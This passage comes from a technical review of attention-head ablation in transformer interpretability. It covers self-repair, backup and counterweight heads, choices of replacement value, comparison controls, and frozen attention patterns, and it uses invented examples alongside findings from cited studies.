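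The paper also shows why credit is not the same as causal effect. Components in the first layer get a lot of credit on almost every prompt, whether or not the task is present. The paper compared the original prompts with matched ones in which no name repeats. Most of the components known to matter for the task appeared much less often as sources on the matched prompts, by 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6 (counting from zero). The first-layer components appeared almost as often as on the original prompts, which suggests that they add much the same thing to every prediction.

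This check requires a second prompt that is identical except that it lacks the task, and the paper had no such prompt for another of its tasks, comparing numbers. Such a prompt would be even harder to find for in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues measure it, because they average over thousands of ordinary texts. For their measure, running full ablation alongside frozen-pattern ablation is still the simplest way to find out how much a head contributes by influencing where other heads attend.

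## MLP layers, redundant heads and self-repair

Removing heads one at a time can mismeasure their contribution even when attention doesn't cause the error. Olsson and colleagues warned that MLP layers make in-context learning "a complicated function of which heads are ablated", and that similar heads can mask each other's effects through the final normalization. A few invented examples show how large these errors can be.

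### Two heads feeding one neuron

A simple MLP neuron adds up what it reads from the residual stream, adds a constant called its bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose heads *a* and *b* each write 1 in the direction that the neuron reads, and the bias is −1:

output = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

The output is 1 with both heads in place and 0 if either is deleted, so ablation attributes the whole effect to each head. The two effects add up to 2, although the output can fall by only 1.

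Now suppose the MLP layer computes min(1, *a* + *b*) instead, which takes two such neurons: max(0, *a* + *b*) − max(0, *a* + *b* − 1). The output is again 1 with both heads, but it stays 1 when either head is removed, so ablating one head at a time shows no effect for either. Removing both reduces the output to 0. Olsson and colleagues described a case like this, in which an MLP mechanism relies on two heads but "can function reasonably well with one".

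Their other example is a head with no meaningful role. Suppose head *c* writes 1 whatever the text says, and a neuron computes max(0, *c* + *s* − 1), where *s* is an informative signal between 0 and 1 from some other head. With *c* in place, the output equals *s*. Without it, the output is always 0. Ablation makes *c* look as important as the head that supplies *s*, when all it does is shift the neuron's bias. (Replacing its output with its average, instead of zero, would leave the neuron working.)

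Freezing the attention patterns prevents none of these errors, since none of them involves a change in attention.

### Similar heads and the final normalization

An attention-only model has no neurons, but it still normalizes the residual stream before computing the logits. Suppose two heads each write 3 in the direction of the right token, and everything else in the stream amounts to 4 at right angles to it. Normalization divides by the length of the whole vector, apart from a constant factor, so the right token's score is

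6 / √(6² + 4²) = 6 / 7.21 = 0.83

Removing one of the heads lowers the score from 0.83 to 3 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.60, and removing both lowers it to 0. The two separate drops of 0.23 add up to 0.46, little more than half of the 0.83 drop from removing both. If the divisor stayed at 7.21, removing either head would lower the score by 0.42, and the separate drops would add up to the joint drop.

This kind of masking makes similar heads look less important than they are, so it can't easily explain why removing induction heads did so much damage in Olsson and colleagues' attention-only models. But it could have hidden the importance of another group of heads that share a job, and the single-head results can't rule that out.

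### An induction head and the MLP block beside it

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small open models and measured how much worse the model became at copying synthetic sequences. For comparison, the study also removed the whole MLP block in the same layer. Both were full zero-ablations. The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations the head's effect lies above the average for 24 random heads.

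| Model | Damage without the head | Damage without the MLP block | Head against random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT 125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT 350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia 70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

Saldaña Ulloa describes the MLP block's effect as comparable to the head's or larger. It was larger in five of the eight models, but in those five the head's effect did not stand out from the effects of random heads. In the other three, removing the head did more harm than removing the MLP block, and Pythia 410M copied better without the block.

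The GPT-2 results suggest redundancy among induction heads. The head removed from the ordinary GPT-2 gave over 90% of its attention to the right token on repeated sequences, yet the model copied slightly better without it, most likely because other induction heads were already doing the same job.

The MLP results are harder to interpret. An MLP block in the ordinary GPT-2 has 24 times as many weights as a head, and the study gives no baseline for removing other MLP blocks. Zeroing a whole block may also shift the input to later layers, much as deleting head *c* does. A large effect therefore shows that copying in some models depends heavily on components that a sweep of the heads doesn't test, but not that the block itself does the copying.

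### How researchers found self-repair

In the cases described so far, no other part of the model compensates for a missing head. Researchers later found that other components do change their output when a head is removed, often in a way that partly compensates for its absence. They call this self-repair.

The first clear example came from GPT-2 Small and the Alice-and-Bob prompts. Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported that removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%. Other heads, which the paper called backup name movers, contributed more after the removal. "Negative" name movers, which normally lower the right name's logit, lowered it less, and one began to raise it.

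McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on a different prompt. For most layers and prompts, the damage was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the logits. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, while late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors learning backups.

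Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. It was usually incomplete, though it sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

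Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of self-repair. One is the final normalization, which they estimate may account for about 30% of it. The Pythia models isolate this cause because their last MLP layer runs alongside the last attention layer instead of after it, so only normalization can compensate for a last-layer head. They found self-repair in these models too. For one last-layer head in Pythia 160M, they examined the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Zeroing the head's output shrank the normalization's divisor on all of these tokens, and replacing that output with the head's output on an unrelated text shrank the divisor on 91% of them.

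The other cause of self-repair is a small number of MLP neurons that partly erase what the head writes. When the head's output disappears, they have less to erase. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had any single explanation.

### Backups or counterweights

Two papers from 2026 explain apparent self-repair differently. The difference matters because the same ablation result can have two causes. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, but deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.4. A later component may be a backup that adds nothing while the head is present and 0.6 when it is missing, or a counterweight that always adds −0.6 times the head's contribution.

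| Logit with | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Both components | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Head deleted | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Later component deleted | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both deleted | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Deleting the head causes a drop of 0.4 in both columns. This understates the head's role if there is a backup, because the head was supplying the full 1.0, but it is accurate if there is a counterweight, because only 0.4 reached the logits. Telling the two cases apart requires the other deletions.

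Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a way to search for backups. A researcher chooses a primary set of heads and then measures the effect of deleting each other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already gone:

score = effect with the primary set gone − effect in the intact model

The researcher then ranks the heads by this score. In the backup column above, the later component scores 0.6. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a head's activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a silent backup from a useless head. For example, when the neuron pair computes min(1, *a* + *b*) at *a* = *b* = 1, neither slightly changing nor fully deleting one head alters the output.

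Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small with the three name movers as the primary set. Eight of the remaining 141 heads are known backups. The method ranked a random backup above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 60% for single ablation. Because backups are so rare, the ranking still produces false alarms, and its average precision was 0.56 out of a possible 1. The results also depended on the choice of primary heads. When they removed other sets of three that did similar damage at similar depth, the 94% fell to about 40%, no better than chance.

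Further tests showed that the backups carry part of the behavior. Removing the name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the known backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held these backups at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond, the preference fell by a further 0.57. The further drop was 0.90 when they did the same with the eight heads that the method ranked highest. Deleting the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

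The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The score was positively correlated with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding induction heads chosen by the method to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five of the eight.

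In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair comes from components that were already counteracting the ablated one, and that the ablation removes this opposition. No backup component needs to activate. A single deletion can't distinguish this explanation from backup activation, so they varied the strength of the disturbance instead.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. Each statement had a partner that differed only in being false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for a little over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to values on a scale they call the dose, *λ*. At *λ* = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value it would take on the partner statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. At each dose, they measured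 how much a later component contributed to the right verdict, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own part + *γ* · *λ*

If *γ* is negative, the component contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. If *γ* is positive, it passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay. One neuron in Gemma-2 9B is a counterweight with an own part of about −0.20 and a *γ* of −0.65. Its fitted contribution is −0.85 in the intact model, −0.20 when the core's signal is removed and +0.46 when the signal is reversed. An ablation study would count the rise from −0.85 to −0.20 as 0.65 of self-repair, although the neuron follows the same linear rule in all three cases.

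Of the 81 later components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual within the normal range of the core's values, but it doesn't rule out smooth curves other than a line. The response levels off outside that range. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical of language models, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

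They also applied the method to the name circuit in GPT-2 Small, changing two of the three name movers. Of the ten heads this change could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the change. The strongest was a negative name mover with a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) also points to the negative heads. When it deleted groups of heads in the same circuit, the largest interaction was between the primary and the negative name movers. The paper also reproduced the backup effect, finding that the backup heads looked fairly unimportant as long as the primary heads were working.

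The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope, so a head can be a counterweight even if it helps the right answer at every dose. The known backups in Gong and colleagues' experiment fit that description as a group, since they contributed before the removal and contributed more after it. Their response also grew as more of the primary heads were removed, which is consistent with a gradual response. Even if the response were perfectly linear, ablation effects would not be additive, just as they aren't when one head erases part of what another wrote.

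In the name circuit, there is good evidence that when a component fails, suppression weakens and helpful heads contribute more. It is still unclear whether some backups are inactive until then. Two of the known backups showed no measurable response in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, but one of the three name movers was still working normally, so these backups might respond only when all three are missing.

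A small ablation effect may therefore understate the contribution of a head that has backups, or correctly measure that of a head whose effect other components counteract. Neither paper supports simply adding the "repaired" amount back to a head's score.

### What frozen patterns block

Freezing attention patterns stops some forms of compensation and leaves others untouched:

| How the model compensates | With frozen patterns |
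|---|---|
| A later head attends to different tokens | Blocked |
| A later head moves different information from the same tokens | Still possible |
| MLP neurons respond to the changed stream | Still possible |
| Normalization enlarges what remains | Still possible, unless the scales are frozen too |

Much of the compensation in the name circuit probably falls in the top row. Ahmad and colleagues compared the name movers' output weights with the weights that each of the ten later heads uses to compute queries, keys and values. Heads whose query weights were better aligned with the name movers' output also responded more strongly to the change (a rank correlation of 0.82). They found no such relationship for key or value weights. This suggests that the name movers affect later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend. However, ten heads are a small sample, and comparing weights gives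 weaker evidence than rerunning the circuit with its attention patterns frozen.

If that is right, freezing would prevent backups from compensating, but it would also keep counterweights at full strength. In the counterweight column of the earlier table, suppose the later component is a head that suppresses the right token by attending to it. Deleting the earlier head with frozen patterns removes 1.0 and leaves the −0.6 in place, so the logit falls from 0.4 to −0.6. The measured effect is 1.0, although the earlier head's net contribution was 0.4. With a backup that depends on attention, the measured effect is also 1.0, which is correct in that case. Freezing the patterns therefore recovers the head's direct contribution in both cases, but doesn't show how much of it the intact model was canceling.

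In models with MLP layers, removing a head can change the activations of neurons that erase its output, even when the head is in the last attention layer, because an MLP layer still follows it. Freezing the attention patterns doesn't prevent this. In the attention-only models, only the final normalization can compensate for a missing induction head, whether or not the patterns are frozen.

Freezing the normalization scales also blocks self-repair through rescaling. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small, the known backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the other heads' scores fell. The method's success at ranking backups above other heads rose from 94% to 98%. So rescaling accounted for some of the apparent repair, but not most of it. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling in the components they checked. This is compatible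 with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because deleting a head usually shrinks the residual stream, whereas swapping a neuron's value for another realistic one doesn't necessarily do so.

### Removing heads together

The most direct remedy is to delete several heads at once and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects. For two heads,

interaction = effect of deleting both − effect of deleting *a* − effect of deleting *b*

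The interaction is −1 for the neuron that needs both heads, because the separate effects count the same loss twice. It is +1 for the pair of neurons that needs at least one of the two heads, and +0.37 for the two heads that share a normalization. A positive value means that ablating the heads one at a time understates their joint effect.

Testing a group of heads chosen in advance takes only one extra pass per batch of texts. For example, deleting all the induction heads in one of the small models would show how much in-context learning remains without them. Deleting all the *other* heads, with the patterns still frozen, would test whether masking has hidden another important group. The induction heads would still attend to the same positions, so if they supply almost all in-context learning, most of it should survive. The early and late losses would be more informative than the score alone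 in a model this damaged. Neither result is known for Olsson and colleagues' models.

Searching for groups without knowing where to look takes much more computation. A six-layer model with 72 heads has 2,556 pairs of heads, and testing them all takes about 35 times as many passes as a single-head sweep. The model also has nearly 60,000 groups of three, and about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible groups in all. *Mechanistic Tomography* measured 240 combinations of deletions on 256 pairs of names, using one sentence template. The circuit it studied has 13 primary, backup and negative name movers, which alone allow 8,192 combinations.

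Gong and colleagues' method avoids most of this computation by starting from a chosen primary set. It needs two passes for each candidate head and two shared passes, or 140 passes for a primary set of three in the 72-head model. Gong and colleagues show that the change in a candidate's effect includes every interaction between it and the primary set, whether with one member or several at once. But the method can find backups only for the set the researcher supplies.

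Another remedy is to average a head's effect over many states of the model. Put the heads in a random order, delete them one after another, and record how much each deletion changes the result. A head's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members, and researchers have also used it to assign credit to the neurons of a network. For two heads, it is simply the average of the effect when a head goes first and the effect when it goes last:

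| Invented case | Effect when deleted first | Effect when deleted last | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron needs both heads | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Either head is enough | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Shared normalization | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the intact model and a model with no heads. Each head would therefore account for a definite percentage of the model's in-context learning. Some percentages could be negative, and the others would then total more than 100%.

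An exact calculation is impossible for 72 heads, but a random sample of orders gives an estimate. A thousand orders would take 72,000 passes per batch, about a thousand times as many as a single-head sweep. On 10,000 texts of 512 tokens, that means processing some 370 billion tokens for one snapshot of one model, which Olsson and colleagues trained on only 10 billion. Using a different small batch of texts for each order would take far less compute but make the estimates noisier.

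Averaging over removal orders has drawbacks besides the computation it needs. Much of the average comes from models that have lost half their heads or more, and these may behave in ways that tell us little about the intact model. If the attention patterns are frozen, the remaining heads also attend as though none had been removed. The average doesn't distinguish two heads that are both essential from two that can replace each other, because each head gets 0.50 in both cases. Comparing a head's effect when it is removed first with its effect when it is removed last does distinguish them. For a suspected group, such as a model's induction heads, a researcher can measure both effects with two ablations per head, one with the rest of the group present and one with it gone.

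## Replacement values and controls

Removing a head means replacing its output with another value. Olsson and colleagues set the head's result vector to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. Other replacement values can be used to answer different questions.

### Four replacement values

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) described the common replacement values in one notation and added a new value. Let *h*(*x*) be a head's result vector on text *x*, and let M(*x*, *a*) be the model's prediction with *a* in place of that vector.

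| Replacement | Ablated model | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(*x*, 0) | Nothing | The average output and everything specific to the text |
| Mean | M(*x*, *h̄*), where *h̄* is the average of *h* over many texts | The average output | Everything specific to the text |
| Resampled | M(*x*, *h*(*x*′)), where *x*′ is another text drawn at random | The usual size and variety of outputs | The link between the output and the text |
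| Optimal | M(*x*, *a*\*), where *a*\* is the constant that changes the model's predictions least | A constant that suits the rest of the model | Everything specific to the text |

The head's output is the sum of its average and a remainder that varies with the input, *h*(*x*) = *h̄* + *v*(*x*). Zeroing removes both parts, mean replacement removes only *v*(*x*), and resampling replaces *v*(*x*) with *v*(*x*′) from another input *x*′.

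A head's average output can be much larger than its variation around that average. Suppose the rest of an attention-only model always makes the logit of "the" about 2 too high, and one head corrects this by writing nearly the same vector at every position of every text. The head lowers the logit by 1.9 in half the texts and by 2.1 in the others. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 3.0, "the" has a logit of 4.0 before the correction, and all other tokens have negligible probability.

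| Head's output | Average loss (nats) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.31 | – |
| Zero | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Resampled | 0.31 | 0.00 |

Zero ablation attributes one nat to this head, although the model uses almost none of the information the head takes from the text. The model depends on the head's correction, but a fixed constant would supply it just as well.

Such a head can also distort the in-context learning score. Removing its correction raises the loss most where the model is unsure, which happens more often early in a text, so the head gets a negative attribution. This might explain some of the heads whose removal seemed to increase in-context learning in Olsson and colleagues' models. A second sweep with mean replacement would test this, because it should shrink these heads' attributions to about zero.

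The choice between zero and mean replacement probably matters less for induction heads. They output almost nothing when there is no match, and otherwise they copy a token that differs from text to text. Their average output should therefore be small, so the two methods should give similar results.

### Choosing a mean or another text

A head's mean output depends on the texts used to compute it. If they all demonstrate the same task, a head that encodes the task writes nearly the same vector on each, so replacing its output with the mean preserves the task information. Averaging over ordinary text, as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* does, avoids this.

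Gong and colleagues average a head's output over all positions in their prompts, while Li and Janson mostly keep a separate mean for each position. Separate means preserve whatever part of the output depends only on position, which could affect a score that compares the 50th token with the 500th. They can also retain information about a prompt's text. Only the longest prompt in a dataset reaches the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own output. Li and Janson pooled the later positions to avoid this.

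The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, which describes the method Redwood's researchers used on induction heads, argues for resampling a head's output rather than replacing it with zero or a mean. The mean may be a vector that the head never writes, just as the average of points around a circle lies at its center, and the model may respond to it unpredictably. Using a constant also removes variation that the model may depend on. The appendix gives the example of a hypothetical model that switches to a spare module whenever its usual one outputs zero. Zeroing the usual module makes it look useless because the spare takes over, while resampling its output hurts the model's performance.

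Resampling adds false information. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, where the model loses information about the text, from spoofing, where the replacement misleads it. They imagine a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. Without the component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component's output on the other input replaces the original, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and its loss is infinite.

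Resampling an induction head's output from another text can spoof the model, because induction heads raise the logits of specific tokens. Suppose a head raises the correct token's logit from 2.0 to 5.0, while a rival token has a logit of 2.0 and an irrelevant name has −1.0. Zeroing the head raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.72. Replacing its output with one from a text where it was copying the irrelevant name also raises that name's logit to 2.0, and the loss reaches 1.10. Participants in an online discussion, *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, raise the same objection to resampling, and one writes that "the ablation determines the task."

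### Optimal ablation and later tests

Li and Janson want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, so they look for the best performance a model can reach when a component supplies no information about the text. A replacement that doesn't depend on the text is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and a random choice can't perform better on average than the best constant. The best constant therefore gives the smallest measured effect of any such replacement. They search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

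They compared the methods on all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using Alice-and-Bob prompts. They measured effects as the KL divergence between the ablated and intact models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. Their benchmark was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Average effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
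|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, a better constant eliminates about 89% of the effect that zero ablation measures. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. Optimal ablation gives the smallest effects of any constant by design, so the rank correlations are more informative than the effect sizes. Zero ablation's ranking of components by importance correlates least with the benchmark's, which is a good reason to distrust it in this setting. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant chosen by optimal ablation may activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task.

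A later benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), was less favorable to optimal ablation. It used several replacement values to search for circuits and measured how far each circuit's behavior was from the full model's, with zero as the best score. For one search method on the name task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation scored 0.30, mean ablation 0.29 and counterfactual ablation 0.03. This comparison favored counterfactual ablation because Mueller and colleagues also used it to evaluate the circuits. In a model they trained to contain a known circuit, the same search recovered the circuit slightly better with mean (0.78 out of 1) or optimal replacement (0.77) than with counterfactual replacement (0.73). These results give no reason to prefer optimal to mean ablation for finding circuits, although Mueller and colleagues fitted the optimal constants separately from the circuit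 search, whereas Li and Janson fit them together. The benchmark doesn't test which of the two better measures a single head. Mueller and colleagues also say that optimal ablation becomes too slow as models grow.

The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for math word problems from Llama 3.1 8B. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zero replacement and 36.3% with mean replacement, a gap smaller than the variation between data samples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Removing the responsible heads restored ordinary addition in every case under zero, mean and a third kind of replacement. This agreement is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because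 differences between methods can't show up in scores of exactly 0% and 100%.

The choice of replacement value can matter more when effects are weaker. When Gong and colleagues tried to identify the name circuit's known backup heads from single ablations, mean replacement ranked a backup above another head 75% of the time, compared with 60% for zero replacement.

### Replacement values with frozen patterns

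When attention patterns are frozen, a strange replacement vector can no longer make later heads attend to the wrong tokens, which is one kind of spoofing. It can still affect the output through those heads' values or by contributing directly to the logits. Figures from ordinary ablations, including Li and Janson's, are therefore a poor guide to how much the choice of replacement value matters with frozen patterns.

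In an attention-only model with frozen patterns and normalization scales, the logits are a linear function of the head's output plus a constant, so the effects of zero and mean replacement on a logit differ by exactly the contribution of the head's mean output, *h̄*. Running both therefore separates the effect of the head's average output from the effect of the part that varies with the text. Only zero replacement matches Olsson and colleagues' algebra exactly, because it subtracts the path terms containing the head and adds nothing.

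Resampling gives the same average logits as mean replacement if the means are computed separately for each position. It never gives a lower average loss, because the loss is a convex function of the logits, so an error in one direction raises the loss more than an equal error in the other direction lowers it. The harm from promoting the wrong name in the induction-head example is of this kind. Resampling also involves two sets of attention patterns, because the inserted output depends on the patterns in the other text, while the later heads must use those of the text under test.

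Optimal ablation is easier in this setting because the loss is convex in the replacement constant, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. For a last-layer head, the mean may be close to the best constant. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant under squared error if the head's output then passes through a linear map that is independent of that output. A last-layer head meets the condition on the map, apart from the normalization scale, because its output reaches the logits through the same matrix on every text. However, language models are trained on log loss rather than squared error.

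MLP layers break these relationships. Mean replacement still has an advantage there, since it avoids the shift in neurons' biases that zeroing can cause.

Mean replacement seems the best default for a frozen-pattern study of in-context learning. It removes the information the head carries from the text without adding false information, and it takes no more compute per pass than zeroing. Running zero replacement as well would keep the results comparable with those from 2022.

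### Comparing a head with other heads

Even with a sensible replacement value, a drop in performance after removing a head doesn't show that the head is special, because removing almost any head may do some harm. Huang used GPT-2 Small to examine this weakness and two others. In the main copying task, the model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples, split them in half before measuring any head, and used one half to select the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them. The separate test matters because heads that rank highest on one set of examples do so partly by chance.

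The study initially removed heads after the output matrix instead of before it, the coding error described earlier. The resulting effects for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. A held-out test might not catch such an error, because the wrong intervention can have perfectly repeatable effects.

Accuracy was a poor measure of a head's effect when it was already close to 100% or at 0%. The model answered 99.5% of the copying examples correctly, but its average log-probability for the right word was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Removing a head could lower that probability a good deal without changing which word the model ranked first. On simple sums, a comparison task, accuracy was 0% and couldn't fall. Huang therefore measured effects in log-probability, which can move in either direction on both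 tasks.

For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five but excluded those five. The layer-matched sets control for the possibility that any head in an influential layer would look important.

| Heads | Average effect of removing one, held-out data (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
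| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

None of the 2,000 comparison sets matched the selected heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Testing the comparison sets needed no extra model runs, because it reused the effects of removing heads one at a time. Any full sweep, including one with frozen patterns, provides the data needed for this test.

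It was less clear that the selected heads mattered specifically for copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on the sums by 0.139 nats, and 7.8% of random sets showed a difference at least as large. In a single larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and the share of random sets that matched it rose to 27.4%. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the difference was 0.492 nats, and no random set matched it. The coding error again produced almost unrelated effects in that model (a correlation of 0.001).

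The sums may not be a fair comparison task. GPT-2 Small gives the right answer a probability of around 0.06% on the sums, compared with 44% on copying. A small drop in the right token's logit lowers its log-probability by almost the same amount at 0.06%, but by only just over half that amount at 44%. Equal damage to the logits therefore looks nearly twice as large on the sums, which makes heads look less specific to copying than they are. A task that the model can do about as well as copying would be a better test.

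These results also don't show which heads perform induction, and Huang doesn't claim they do. Three of the five selected heads are in the first layer, where induction heads can't form. The study let attention patterns in later layers change after each removal, so these heads may matter because later heads depend on their output to attend correctly. Huang also replaced head outputs only with zeros. If later layers depend on a constant that a head writes, zeroing that head's output will do harm in both halves of the data, and the harm will exceed most comparisons. Repeating the study with mean replacement and frozen attention patterns would help separate these explanations.

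Comparison heads are also more informative when a study reports more than one measure. In one *Spectral Probe-Circuits* experiment, removing four chosen first-layer heads reduced accuracy on a test task from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others from the same layer left it at 84.7%. The loss on ordinary text rose from 1.706 to 1.823 without the chosen heads and to 1.802 without the others. The chosen heads therefore mattered much more than the others for the task, but only slightly more for predicting ordinary text.

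### How strong is evidence from ablation?

In their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) call head ablation "the strongest available method for validating mechanistic explanations." They argue that attention patterns reveal only correlations, since a head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the prediction. If removing a head makes the model worse, they write, the head must have contributed causally.

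Ablation is stronger evidence than observation. For in-context learning, the phase change alone couldn't rule out a common cause, but removing heads could. However, ablation is not clearly the strongest kind of intervention. Causal scrubbing and designed attention patterns both come closer to testing an explanation, since many different explanations predict that deleting a head will do harm.

Worse predictions after an intervention also don't by themselves show that a head contributes to in-context learning. The faulty code in Huang's study damaged predictions without isolating any head. The head that corrects the logit of "the" does contribute causally, but not by using context. Kadem and Zheng discuss several other problems, including unusual internal states, backup heads and rankings that change with the metric. They say that the field has no principled way to tell when unusual states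 invalidate a conclusion.

They overstate the 2022 experiments when they write that removing induction heads "selectively impairs few-shot learning while preserving other capabilities." Olsson and colleagues' ablations measured the difference in loss between late and early tokens in small models, not few-shot performance.

Huang's position, that an ablation result needs further checks before it can be trusted, is more convincing, even though the evidence comes from two closely related small models. It is compatible with the claim that ablation gives better evidence than observation. The 2022 result for small attention-only models also passes most of Huang's checks. Olsson and colleagues used loss rather than accuracy, and they measured the effect of removing each head, so each induction head can be compared with all the others. They identified induction heads with a separate test on random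 tokens rather than by their ablation effects, which avoids the selection problem that held-out data addresses.

### What a claim needs to state

Readers can judge a frozen-pattern result only if they know these details:

| Detail | Why it matters | The 2022 small-model ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value and where it goes in | Zero also removes the head's average output | Zero, before the output matrix |
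| Metric | Accuracy can saturate, and a score can hide changes in early loss | Late loss minus early loss |
| Comparison heads | Removing almost any head may do harm | All other heads in the model |
| Data split | Choosing heads by their effects exaggerates those effects | Heads chosen by a separate test |
| Attention patterns | Freezing excludes influence on later attention | Frozen |
| Normalization scales | Recomputing them changes every other contribution | Not stated |

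Papers can be ambiguous even about whether they froze attention patterns. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) says that queries, keys and softmax are "unchanged" when it zeroes selected heads. That is true in the heads' own layer whether later layers' patterns are frozen or recomputed, so readers can't tell from this description which method the paper used.

With invented numbers, a complete claim might read: "We froze all attention patterns and normalization scales and replaced this head's result vector with its mean over ordinary text. On texts not used to choose the head, the loss rose by 0.37 nats at the 500th token and 0.02 at the 50th. Replacing any of the other 11 heads in its layer in the same way raised the loss at the 500th token by at most 0.06 nats."

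## Ablations of induction heads in larger models

The 2022 ablations covered models of up to six layers and measured only the difference between late and early loss. Researchers have since removed induction heads from models with up to 20 billion parameters. Most of them tested whether a model could still learn a task from examples in its prompt.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested two widely used open models in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Yin and Steinhardt compare induction heads with function-vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, by Kapl and colleagues, repeats that comparison in newly trained models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, by Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), studies how models recall lists.

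| Study | Models | Heads removed | Replacement | Measure |
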